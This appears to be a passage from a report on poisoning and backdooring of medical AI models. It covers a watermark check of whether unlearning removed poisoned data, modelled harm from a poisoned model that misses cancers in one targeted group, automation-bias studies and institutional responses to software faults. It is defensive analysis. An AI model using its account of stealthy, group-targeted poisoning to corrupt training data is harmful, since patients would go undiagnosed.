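Their check uses harmless marks instead of real poison. Before training, the owner adds faint random noise to some of the images and keeps a record of it. The noise has little effect on the model's accuracy but leaves a trace in its parameters. After training, the owner uses the repair method to delete the marked images and then looks for the trace. For each image, let ξ be the noise, ε its strength and g the change to the original image that would most increase the model's error. The score is

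(g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖)

If the repair has removed all trace of the noise, the scores average about 0, with a standard deviation of 1. With 750 marked images, chance would rarely move the average more than 0.07 from 0, so an average of 0.2 would show that the model still depended on images whose influence the repair was supposed to remove.

This check requires only one training run, whereas some earlier ones required hundreds. But the marks have to be in the data before training starts, so a network that did not add them would have to train a second model to use the check. The check also tests the repair method, not whether a particular attack has been repaired. A method that removes every mark can still leave a backdoor in place if the owner never found the samples that caused it.

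## What undetected errors do to patients

Poisoning harms a patient only when somebody acts on the model's wrong answer. Suppose the hospital network's model marks a scan as clear although it shows an early cancer. If the radiologist disagrees and recalls the patient, the error does no harm. If the radiologist accepts the answer, the patient goes home reassured, without a biopsy or treatment, and the tumour grows until it causes symptoms or a later scan shows it. The network can discover the error only then, and only if somebody reviews the earlier scan.

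The harm from a delayed diagnosis depends on the disease. A slow-growing cancer may be just as treatable two years later, while an aggressive one may have spread. According to Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială, mai eficientă decât doi radiologi*, a Romanian news report, breast cancers that appear between screening rounds are often more aggressive or advanced, and harder to treat, than those found by screening. It gives an estimate that 20% to 30% of these cancers could have been found on the previous mammogram.

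Those misses can happen without an attacker. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people in the United States each year. A few dozen more missed cancers at one hospital network could easily go unnoticed.

### Missed cancers in a targeted group

Suppose the network screens 100,000 people. Of these, 600 have cancer, and 60 of them belong to a group an attacker has targeted. A clean model finds 85% of the cancers in every group, but the poisoned model finds only 45% of those in the targeted group.

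| | Cancers | Found by the clean model | Found by the poisoned model | Extra missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted group | 60 | 51 (85%) | 27 (45%) | 24 |
| Everyone else | 540 | 459 (85%) | 459 (85%) | 0 |
| Total | 600 | 510 (85%) | 486 (81%) | 24 |

Overall sensitivity falls by only four percentage points, which the network might attribute to a new scanner or a change in its patients. But for someone in the targeted group who has cancer, the chance that the model misses it rises from 15% to 55%. The group has 10% of the cancers but now accounts for 29% of the missed ones (33 of 114). The attacker may intend this gap, since Abtahi and colleagues include ideological hostility towards a particular population among the possible motives.

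Radiologists may catch some of the 24 extra missed cancers, and later treatment may still work for others, so the misses won't necessarily cause 24 deaths. But the harm grows for as long as the poison stays hidden. Suppose the network screens everyone every two years, and 60 new cancers develop in the targeted group before each later round. If every missed cancer causes symptoms before the next round, the poison delays 24 diagnoses a round, or 96 over four rounds.

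If the missed cancers cause no symptoms, they accumulate. The next table assumes that the poisoned model has a fresh 45% chance of finding each cancer at every round, compared with 85% for a clean model. The last column gives the total extra time these patients wait for a diagnosis.

| Round | Undetected afterwards, clean model | Undetected afterwards, poisoned model | Total extra waiting by the next round |
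|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 33 | 48 years |
| 2 | 10 | 51 | 130 years |
| 3 | 11 | 61 | 231 years |
| 4 | 11 | 67 | 343 years |

Four rounds cause about seven times as much extra waiting as one, because patients the model missed early are still waiting while it misses new ones. A real programme would fall between these two cases. In Abtahi and colleagues' hypothetical lung cancer scenario, the hospitals discover the poisoning only years later, when they review past patterns of disease.

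### False diagnoses

Poison that makes the model flag healthy people can affect far more patients, because most people screened are healthy. MASAI, a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, compared mammography screening with and without AI. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

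At that rate, the network would give false alarms to 1,491 of its 99,400 healthy people. If poisoning lowered specificity by one percentage point, another 994 healthy people would get false alarms, about 40 for each extra cancer missed in the earlier example. The share of flagged people who had cancer would fall from 25% to 17%.

Most of these people would learn within weeks that they were healthy, but some would have a needless biopsy first. Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues write that a false diagnosis causes distress, while a hindered one may be life-threatening, but they measured neither effect. The extra tests also take up appointments that patients with cancer need.

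Patients are more likely to receive needless treatment when doctors cannot wait for confirmation. A doctor who suspects a serious infection may start antibiotics at once. If the patient actually has heart failure, the wrong answer leads to unnecessary antibiotics and delays treatment for the heart failure.

### Whether clinicians catch the errors

A hospital may expect its staff to catch a poisoned model's errors before they reach patients. Several experiments have tested whether clinicians notice wrong advice from AI, though none involved a poisoned model. They measure reliance on wrong advice, which researchers call automation bias when it is excessive. Such reliance is only one step between poisoning and harm.

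The experiment that most resembles poisoning is Jabbour and colleagues' 2023 study in *JAMA*, because its AI models made consistent errors. Hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states used written cases with chest X-rays to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, they assessed two cases without AI, six with an AI model's predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the cases had systematically biased predictions, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety site. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over (OR Manager, 2023).

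Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased models lowered it by 11.3 points. Half the clinicians also saw explanations, which University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes as heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray that influenced the model. With these explanations, the gain from the standard model rose to 4.4 points. But Healthcare Dive reports that the explanations recovered only 2.3 points of the loss from the biased models, a difference that could be due to chance. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, which should have revealed the bias.

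An average over all patients can hide harm to one group, as it can in the decision to suspend a model. An AI system that gave advice without explanations would still raise clinicians' average accuracy if its advice was biased in fewer than about one case in five.

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead radiologists too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested grades that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

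Inexperienced radiologists graded 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The figures were 81% and 25% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82% and 46% for very experienced ones. Part of each gap may come from the help that correct suggestions gave, so the study does not show how much worse the radiologists did with wrong suggestions than they would have done alone.

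In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from England's breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted the mammograms unaided, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The final test set had 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the tool had missed. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the readers' median sensitivity for those cancers fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. They also made slightly fewer fixations per second on these cases (0.44 compared with 0.47).

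In the screening example, the poisoned model misses 24 extra cancers. If radiologists found 71% of them, 7 would remain undetected. If they found 39%, about 15 would. This is only an illustration, because the study was small and the researchers had filled its test set with the tool's mistakes.

False alarms had the opposite effect in the same study. Among healthy cases that the tool had wrongly flagged, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. The tool gave each flagged area a suspicion score, and low scores may have reassured readers about areas that would otherwise have worried them. In one healthy case, where the scores were 10% and 35%, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without the tool and two did with it.

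Less experienced readers may find false alarms harder to dismiss. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23% of readings, down from 63%. Very experienced readers were unaffected. Poisoning that makes a model miss disease may be harder for experts to catch than poisoning that causes false alarms, because an expert can inspect the place a false alarm marks but has nothing to check when the model misses a cancer.

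### Wrong advice from language models

Doctors also consult language models, which can produce fluent arguments for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

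Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The advice was optional, but about 70% used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Only half the cases contained errors, so if scores on the rest were unaffected, scores on the flawed cases fell by about 28 points. Sánchez notes that the trial cannot show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group.

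A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning system with 72 trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the six recommendations again contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, which combined ratings from three language models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without warnings. No group received error-free advice, so it is unclear how much of the damage from the errors the warnings prevented.

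Such warnings could help against poisoning if the models that rate the advice don't have the same fault. They might have it if someone spread a false medical claim across the web and several companies trained their models on it.

Both trials used planted errors. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) instead studied an assistant's own errors. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, with access to the assistant's suggestions assigned at random. The doctor's three diagnoses included a correct one in 62% of consultations without the suggestions and 75% with them.

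When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 56% of the consultations where they could see the suggestion and 39% of those where it was hidden. Many of the shared errors would therefore probably have happened even if the doctors hadn't seen the suggestion, and the 17-point difference was not statistically significant. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

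This result suggests a limit on how much harm an attacker can do. Doctors may readily accept a plausible wrong diagnosis, but some would have made it without the model, so the poison adds less harm. A wrong diagnosis that no doctor would otherwise make could add more harm, but doctors are more likely to reject it.

### Whether the findings still hold

These findings remain relevant even though companies have since released newer models, which probably make fewer mistakes. In most of the experiments, researchers planted or simulated the errors, so they measured how people respond to wrong advice rather than how often a particular model gives it. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. People seem to have a general difficulty with advice they cannot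 easily check, and better models will not remove it.

The exact percentages are less likely to hold in clinical practice. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the main test in Dratsch and colleagues' study, and half the recommendations given to the flawed-advice groups in the language model trials. Clinicians who see an error once in a thousand cases may check less carefully than people who see one every few minutes. A more accurate model could make this worse, because clinicians would have less reason to check.

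None of these studies followed real patients treated on deliberately wrong advice, and such a trial would be unethical. The evidence supports the claim that wrong advice can lead to wrong decisions, but we have to infer how much this would harm patients from what doctors know about delayed or mistaken treatment of each disease.

### Why a consistent error may do more harm

An attacker who makes the model miss 24 cancers in one group causes as many misses in the first screening round as a fault that adds 24 misses at random. Suppose none of the missed cancers has caused symptoms by the time patients return for the second round. A model that missed a cancer at random will probably find it then. With 24 extra random misses, the model misses 114 of the 600 cancers, or 19%. If it misses the same share each round, about 5 of the 24 would remain undetected after the second round and 1 after the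 third. But if the poison makes the model fail on the same 24 people every time, all 24 would remain undetected.

Consistent errors can also be hard for individual clinicians to notice. If 50 radiologists share the work, the 24 extra misses come to about one for every two of them, too few for anyone to see a pattern. Hundreds of US hospitals used one sepsis model before an independent evaluation found that it missed two thirds of cases. The attacker can also target the conditions where errors do the most harm. In the estimate of diagnostic harm that Sánchez cites, fifteen conditions account for more than half of the deaths and permanent disabilities.

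Sound AI can reduce the number of people who might notice errors. In MASAI, screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Giving up the AI would therefore also harm patients. But if a poisoned model replaced a sound one in such a programme, fewer human readings would be left to catch the cancers it missed.

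A consistent error has one advantage for patients over random misses. Once the network knows the pattern, it can recall only the targeted group, while random misses leave no such group to recall. If the group makes up a tenth of the 100,000 people screened, the network can recall 10,000 people instead of all of them.

No experiment that Sánchez reviews directly tests whether consistent errors harm patients more than random ones. Jabbour and colleagues compared biased predictions with standard ones rather than with an equal number of random mistakes, and each clinician saw only three biased cases, which gave them little chance to recognise a pattern. Alber and colleagues' poisoning experiment measured the language models' answers but not what doctors did with them. A better test would give two groups of clinicians the same number of wrong answers. For one group, the wrong answers would all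 concern one kind of patient, and for the other they would be scattered across patients. The test would also run long enough for clinicians to learn when to distrust the model.

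## What undetected errors do to institutions

A hospital network that discovers a consistent error in its cancer model has to find the affected patients, tell them and the regulators, repair the model and answer for the harm. No documented case of poisoning shows how this works in practice, so the nearest evidence comes from accidental faults in clinical software. Two such faults in England, neither involving corrupted training data, lasted for years before anyone understood them.

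### Missed invitations to breast screening

England's breast screening programme invites women for a mammogram every three years between the ages of about 50 and 70. In May 2018, the health secretary told Parliament that a faulty computer algorithm had left an estimated 450,000 women without their final invitation since 2009, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the management of health screening* (2019). Cancer Research UK's *450000 women missed out on breast screening appointments due to computer error* (2018) reports the official estimate at the time that the error had shortened between 135 and 270 lives.

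The government then commissioned the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018), which describes how the problem came to light. Public Health England, the agency that checked the programme's quality, introduced an IT system in 2016 that let it see women's screening records across the country for the first time. In March 2017, one local unit noticed that the software used a woman's year of birth but not the month. The supplier replied that the software was working as designed. Public Health England found the pattern in national data in January 2018 and told ministers in March.

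Routine monitoring had missed the pattern because the women affected were a very small share of everyone screened. The performance target also did not specify whether "70" ended at a woman's 70th birthday or the day before her 71st. NHS England, which runs the health service, told the National Audit Office that national figures were unlikely to reveal even omissions on this scale. A hospital manager, not the national figures, revealed a fault in cervical screening in 2018, when 43,220 women did not receive their invitation letters.

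Public Health England's *Internal PHE investigation into the national breast screening incident of 2018* (2018) attributes the incident to a mismatch between two definitions of age. The software was not faulty in the way ministers had thought. Since the 1980s, the programme had chosen women by calendar year, so that each received her final invitation in the year she turned 68, 69 or 70. In November 2013, a new official specification required units to keep inviting women until they reached 71. Nobody changed the software to match, and the independent review found no evidence that anyone had meant to change the policy.

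The estimates of harm shrank as officials worked this out.

| Date | Women thought to have missed an invitation | Lives possibly shortened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | 450,000 | 135–270 |
| June 2018 | Up to 174,000 | Fewer than 75 |
| December 2018 | About 122,000 under the 2013 specification, or about 5,000 under the older practice | 0–34 |

Selbie (2018), then head of Public Health England, gave the June figures in *Duncan Selbie's Friday message*. The final range for lives shortened comes from Brine's (2018) ministerial statement, *Independent Breast Screening Review*. Even that range is uncertain. Paul Pharoah, a cancer epidemiologist at Cambridge, told The BMJ that nobody knew the effect of missing one last screen after 20 years of screening. Missing that screen may have spared as many as 800 women needless biopsies and operations.

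The first count was an upper limit that included women who had died or moved away. Officials had also applied the 2013 specification to women due for screening as early as 2009. By the time they corrected this, Public Health England had written to 195,565 women. It offered about 122,000 an extra screen, and staff in local units worked evenings and weekends to provide them. The units had learned of the problem on the same day as the public.

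A hospital network could similarly overstate the effect of poisoning. In the earlier screening example, the poisoned model missed 114 cancers, but a clean model would have missed 90 of them. Announcing 114 on the first day would exaggerate the damage almost fivefold, but waiting for an exact figure would delay treatment for the 24 patients harmed by the poisoning. The independent review concluded that the health secretary was right to make an announcement, given the advice he had received. Its main criticism was that Public Health England had investigated for three months without understanding the cause, partly because it did not fully consider advice from researchers and its own quality team.

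### Wrong heart-risk scores

QRISK2 is a calculator that estimates a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Doctors use it to decide whether to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. The company ClinRisk developed it, and another, TPP, built it into SystmOne, a records system for general practitioners (GPs).

Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that the tool lacked some clinical codes before TPP integrated it, and that translating codes from one medical coding system to another introduced further errors. The calculator could therefore get a patient's history wrong when it filled in the details from the record, but it gave the right score when a doctor typed them in by hand.

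Some of the errors dated from 2009, but TPP did not identify them until April 2016. GP leaders said pop-up messages had warned of possible inaccuracies for some months, according to Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors*. In May, TPP disabled the tool on the instructions of the MHRA, the UK's medical device regulator. The MHRA (2016) announced in June that TPP had fixed the tool and that the overall risk to patients was low.

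This time, the estimates grew. The first lists of patients went back only to October 2015 and had about 20 names per GP partner. By June, TPP put the total at 260,000 to 270,000 patients across 2,600 practices. Pulse later reported that NHS England's latest figure was closer to 300,000.

The practices then had to carry out a look-back, a review of past patients whose care the fault may have affected. The average error was small, so it mattered mainly when it moved a patient across a treatment threshold. The threshold for offering a statin was 10%, for example, so a doctor might not have offered one to a patient whose true risk was 11% if the calculator gave 9%. *In full*, Geddes's letter from NHS England to the practices, gave first priority to patients who were not taking statins and whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more. A public body traced patients who had moved to practices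 with other records systems.

The look-back could not fully reconstruct what should have happened. The new scores used current data, so a higher score might reflect either the fault or the patient's older age. For patients already taking statins, nobody could calculate what their risk would have been without the drug. The network could avoid the first problem with its cancer model if it had kept the original scans.

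The practices were also slow to start. Pulse's *Half of practices haven’t begun reviews of incorrect QRISK scores* reports NHS England's warning that about half of the 2,500 affected practices had not opened their lists. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) offered practices £6.50, funded by TPP, for each affected patient. Practices had until the end of October 2017 to start any treatment, 18 months after TPP identified the fault. Neither that document nor the MHRA's notice estimates how many heart attacks or strokes the wrong scores caused.

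Both faults lasted much longer than the 6 to 12 months that Abtahi and colleagues say it commonly takes to detect poisoning. They show that a fault can last for years even when nobody is hiding it, though two well-known failures can't establish a typical delay.

### Recalls of AI devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) examined 950 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and found 182 recalls involving 60 of them (6.3%). Manufacturers attributed 109 recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delays or loss of function. Most of the others concerned physical or biochemical hazards, since some of these devices are machines that contain AI.

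Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) began within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for all devices cleared by the same route. When the study ended, 108 recalls were still unresolved, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, using data up to August 2024. The median time from approval to recall was 458 days, or about 15 months. A 2025 study, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, had reported the same 43 recalls. The later count does not independently confirm the earlier one, because both studies started from the FDA's list.

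Ren and colleagues also looked at problems reported for the recalled devices. The most common involved how people used the device (12 devices), how its software ran (11) and what output it gave (10). They conclude that problems with use most often triggered recalls, but their data show only that someone had reported these problems, not that the problems caused the recalls.

Both studies linked recalls to a lack of clinical testing. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies recalled 7.8% of the devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one. Better testing before sale might therefore prevent many ordinary faults, though it could still miss a backdoor.

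Neither study reports tampering as a separate cause, so a recall for poisoning would probably appear as a diagnostic error. Lee and colleagues also left out software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls. If a vendor removed poisoned data during routine retraining without realising there had been an attack, the repair would not appear in these figures.

### Reporting the fault and telling patients

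These are the main US and European deadlines for reporting harm from a suspect model that counts as a medical device.

| Rules | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, harm to a patient | Hospital | 10 working days for a death or serious injury |
| FDA, harm or a dangerous malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 days, or 5 working days if it must act urgently to prevent serious harm |
| FDA, recall to reduce a health risk | Manufacturer | 10 working days after starting the recall |
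| EU Medical Device Regulation, serious incident | Manufacturer | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for a serious public health threat |

The deadlines for reporting harm run from when the hospital or manufacturer becomes aware of the incident, so stealthy poisoning can delay the report by years. If the hospital network attributed its missed cancers to dense breast tissue, it would not think it had anything to report. But it does not need proof of an attack to file a report, because the FDA's rules cover any device that may have contributed to a death or serious injury.

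The EU's AI Act has its own system for reporting serious incidents with high-risk AI. For medical devices, it covers only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as those against discrimination. A model's failure in one ethnic group might qualify. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices.

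It is less clear how these duties apply to a hospital network that trains its own model, because most of them fall on manufacturers. The EU partly exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses itself, but not if the institution transfers them to another legal entity. A network of legally separate hospitals might therefore lose the exemption by sharing one model.

In England, health care providers have a legal duty to tell patients about serious safety incidents and to apologise. The United States has no single national rule, though some states, including Pennsylvania, require hospitals to inform patients in writing.

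Around 3 in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in England receive a normal result but develop cancer before their next appointment, according to *Interval cancers explained in the NHS Breast Screening Programme*. That is about 6,000 women a year. The screening programme re-examines their earlier mammograms, and *Interval cancers and applying duty of candour* says that the women can ask for the results. These reviews could also help reveal a poisoned model if someone compared them across patients.

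### Who is responsible

The QRISK2 case shows how responsibility can be shared in practice. TPP paid towards the reviews, but the GPs had to carry them out. A GP leader warned that it would be "difficult to defend" a practice that had not checked its list. TPP's payment dealt with the cost of the extra work but left open whether any patient deserved compensation.

The person who poisoned the data is most clearly to blame, but the network may never identify them, or they may be unable to pay. Patients would then seek compensation from the vendor, which might have failed to check its data, or from the hospital, which might have ignored warnings. If the attacker was a technician at one of the contributing hospitals, it is uncertain whether that hospital would be liable for its employee's sabotage.

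The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, settles part of the liability question by treating software, including AI, as a product. A patient harmed by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent, and the manufacturer cannot reduce its liability by pointing out that an attacker contributed to the harm.

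Under the directive, a manufacturer can generally escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some backdoors are practically impossible to detect by inspecting a model, but it is unclear whether this defence would cover them. A court might decide that the manufacturer could still have found the problem by checking how it obtained and trained the model. In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law, and courts have not settled whether software counts as a product.

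It would also be hard to prove which patients the poison had harmed. In the screening example, the poisoned model missed 33 cancers in the targeted group, and a clean model would have missed 9 of them. The chance that the poison caused any given miss is therefore 24/33, or 73%. If a court asked only whether the poison more likely than not caused a patient's missed diagnosis, all 33 patients might win their claims, including the 9 whose cancers a clean model would have missed.

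Now suppose that weaker poison lowered the model's sensitivity in that group from 85% to 75%. The model would miss 15 cancers, 6 of them because of the poison. Each patient could show only a 40% chance that the poison was responsible, so all 15 might lose. Courts do not always treat statistics this simply, and patients would also have to show that an earlier diagnosis would have helped them. But the example suggests that stealthier poison could make compensation harder to obtain, as well as the attack harder to detect.

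### One supplier, many hospitals

If a vendor sells the same poisoned model to many hospitals, the attacker has to succeed only once. Abtahi and colleagues project that a poisoned medical model from a single vendor could affect 50 to 200 institutions at once. An accidental error can spread even further. The MHRA estimated that the QRISK2 fault could have affected 35% of GP practices, according to Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients’ medication doses* (2016).

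Spreading the errors across hospitals also makes them harder to detect. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same model, and each sees six cancers a year in the targeted group. Suppose also that poisoning lowers the model's sensitivity for these cancers from 85% to 45%.

| | Missed by a clean model | Missed by the poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| One hospital, per year | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| All 100 hospitals, per year | 90 | 330 |

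A hospital that missed three cancers in a year would have little reason to suspect the model, because even with a clean model, about five of the 100 hospitals would miss three or more by chance. The pattern is obvious only when someone adds up the results across hospitals. The vendor is in a good position to do this, but hospitals would have to report their missed cancers to it.

Public databases may miss faults in medical devices. Ren and colleagues looked in the FDA's adverse event reports and in safety notices from 18 European countries. They found no matching report or notice for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They searched by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some. Still, the result suggests that companies often learn of faults in other ways.

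A single supplier also makes parts of the response easier. TPP could correct QRISK2 for every practice at once and generate lists of affected patients from its own records. While the tool was out of use, doctors could use an online version without the fault. A hospital would not have such an easy substitute if every vendor had built its product on the same poisoned model.

### Losing trust and keeping quiet

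Clinicians may stop using a model even after the network has repaired it, which could do more damage than the poison did. If AI improved detection in the screening example by as much as it did in the MASAI trial, abandoning the repaired model would mean about 40 more missed cancers per round, compared with the 24 that the poison added.

There is little evidence on how often this happens. Lee and colleagues write that recalls "may undermine" the confidence of clinicians and patients, but they did not test this. Digital Health's *MHRA issues alert over QRisk2 calculator in TPP* (2016) reports that GPs worried the QRISK2 fault would reduce public confidence, but this was an opinion about patients' confidence rather than doctors'.

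The best available measurement also comes from patients, in a survey that the Independent Breast Screening Review sent to about 122,000 women who had received letters about the missed invitations. Most of those who replied said the experience had not reduced their trust in the programme, though many had felt anxious, angry or let down. Only 2,496 women (about 2%) replied, and they may not have been typical. The women had also missed an invitation rather than received a wrong result. Patients whom a model had wrongly cleared of cancer might react more strongly.

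An institution has a reason to keep quiet about a fault if it expects to lose trust, and it may also face lawsuits, lose business and have to pay for a look-back. After the QRISK2 fault, the health department stopped NHS organisations from negotiating new contracts with TPP. The foreword to HSE's *BreastCheck Interval Cancer Report 2020* (2020), on breast screening in Ireland, lists litigation among the issues that the service must handle openly to keep the public's trust.

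In 2018, it emerged that Ireland's cervical screening programme had re-examined earlier tests from women who later developed cancer, but had not told most of the women whose results had changed. The scandal that followed was partly about the misread tests but largely about the failure to tell the women.

Institutions could draw the opposite lesson from England's breast screening case, because ministers disclosed the problem early and then learned that they had greatly overstated it. Another institution might reasonably wait for better figures, and outsiders would struggle to tell this caution from concealment. The months of pop-up warnings before TPP disabled QRISK2 are similarly ambiguous. Nobody can tell how common concealment is from the public cases, because successful cover-ups would not be among them.
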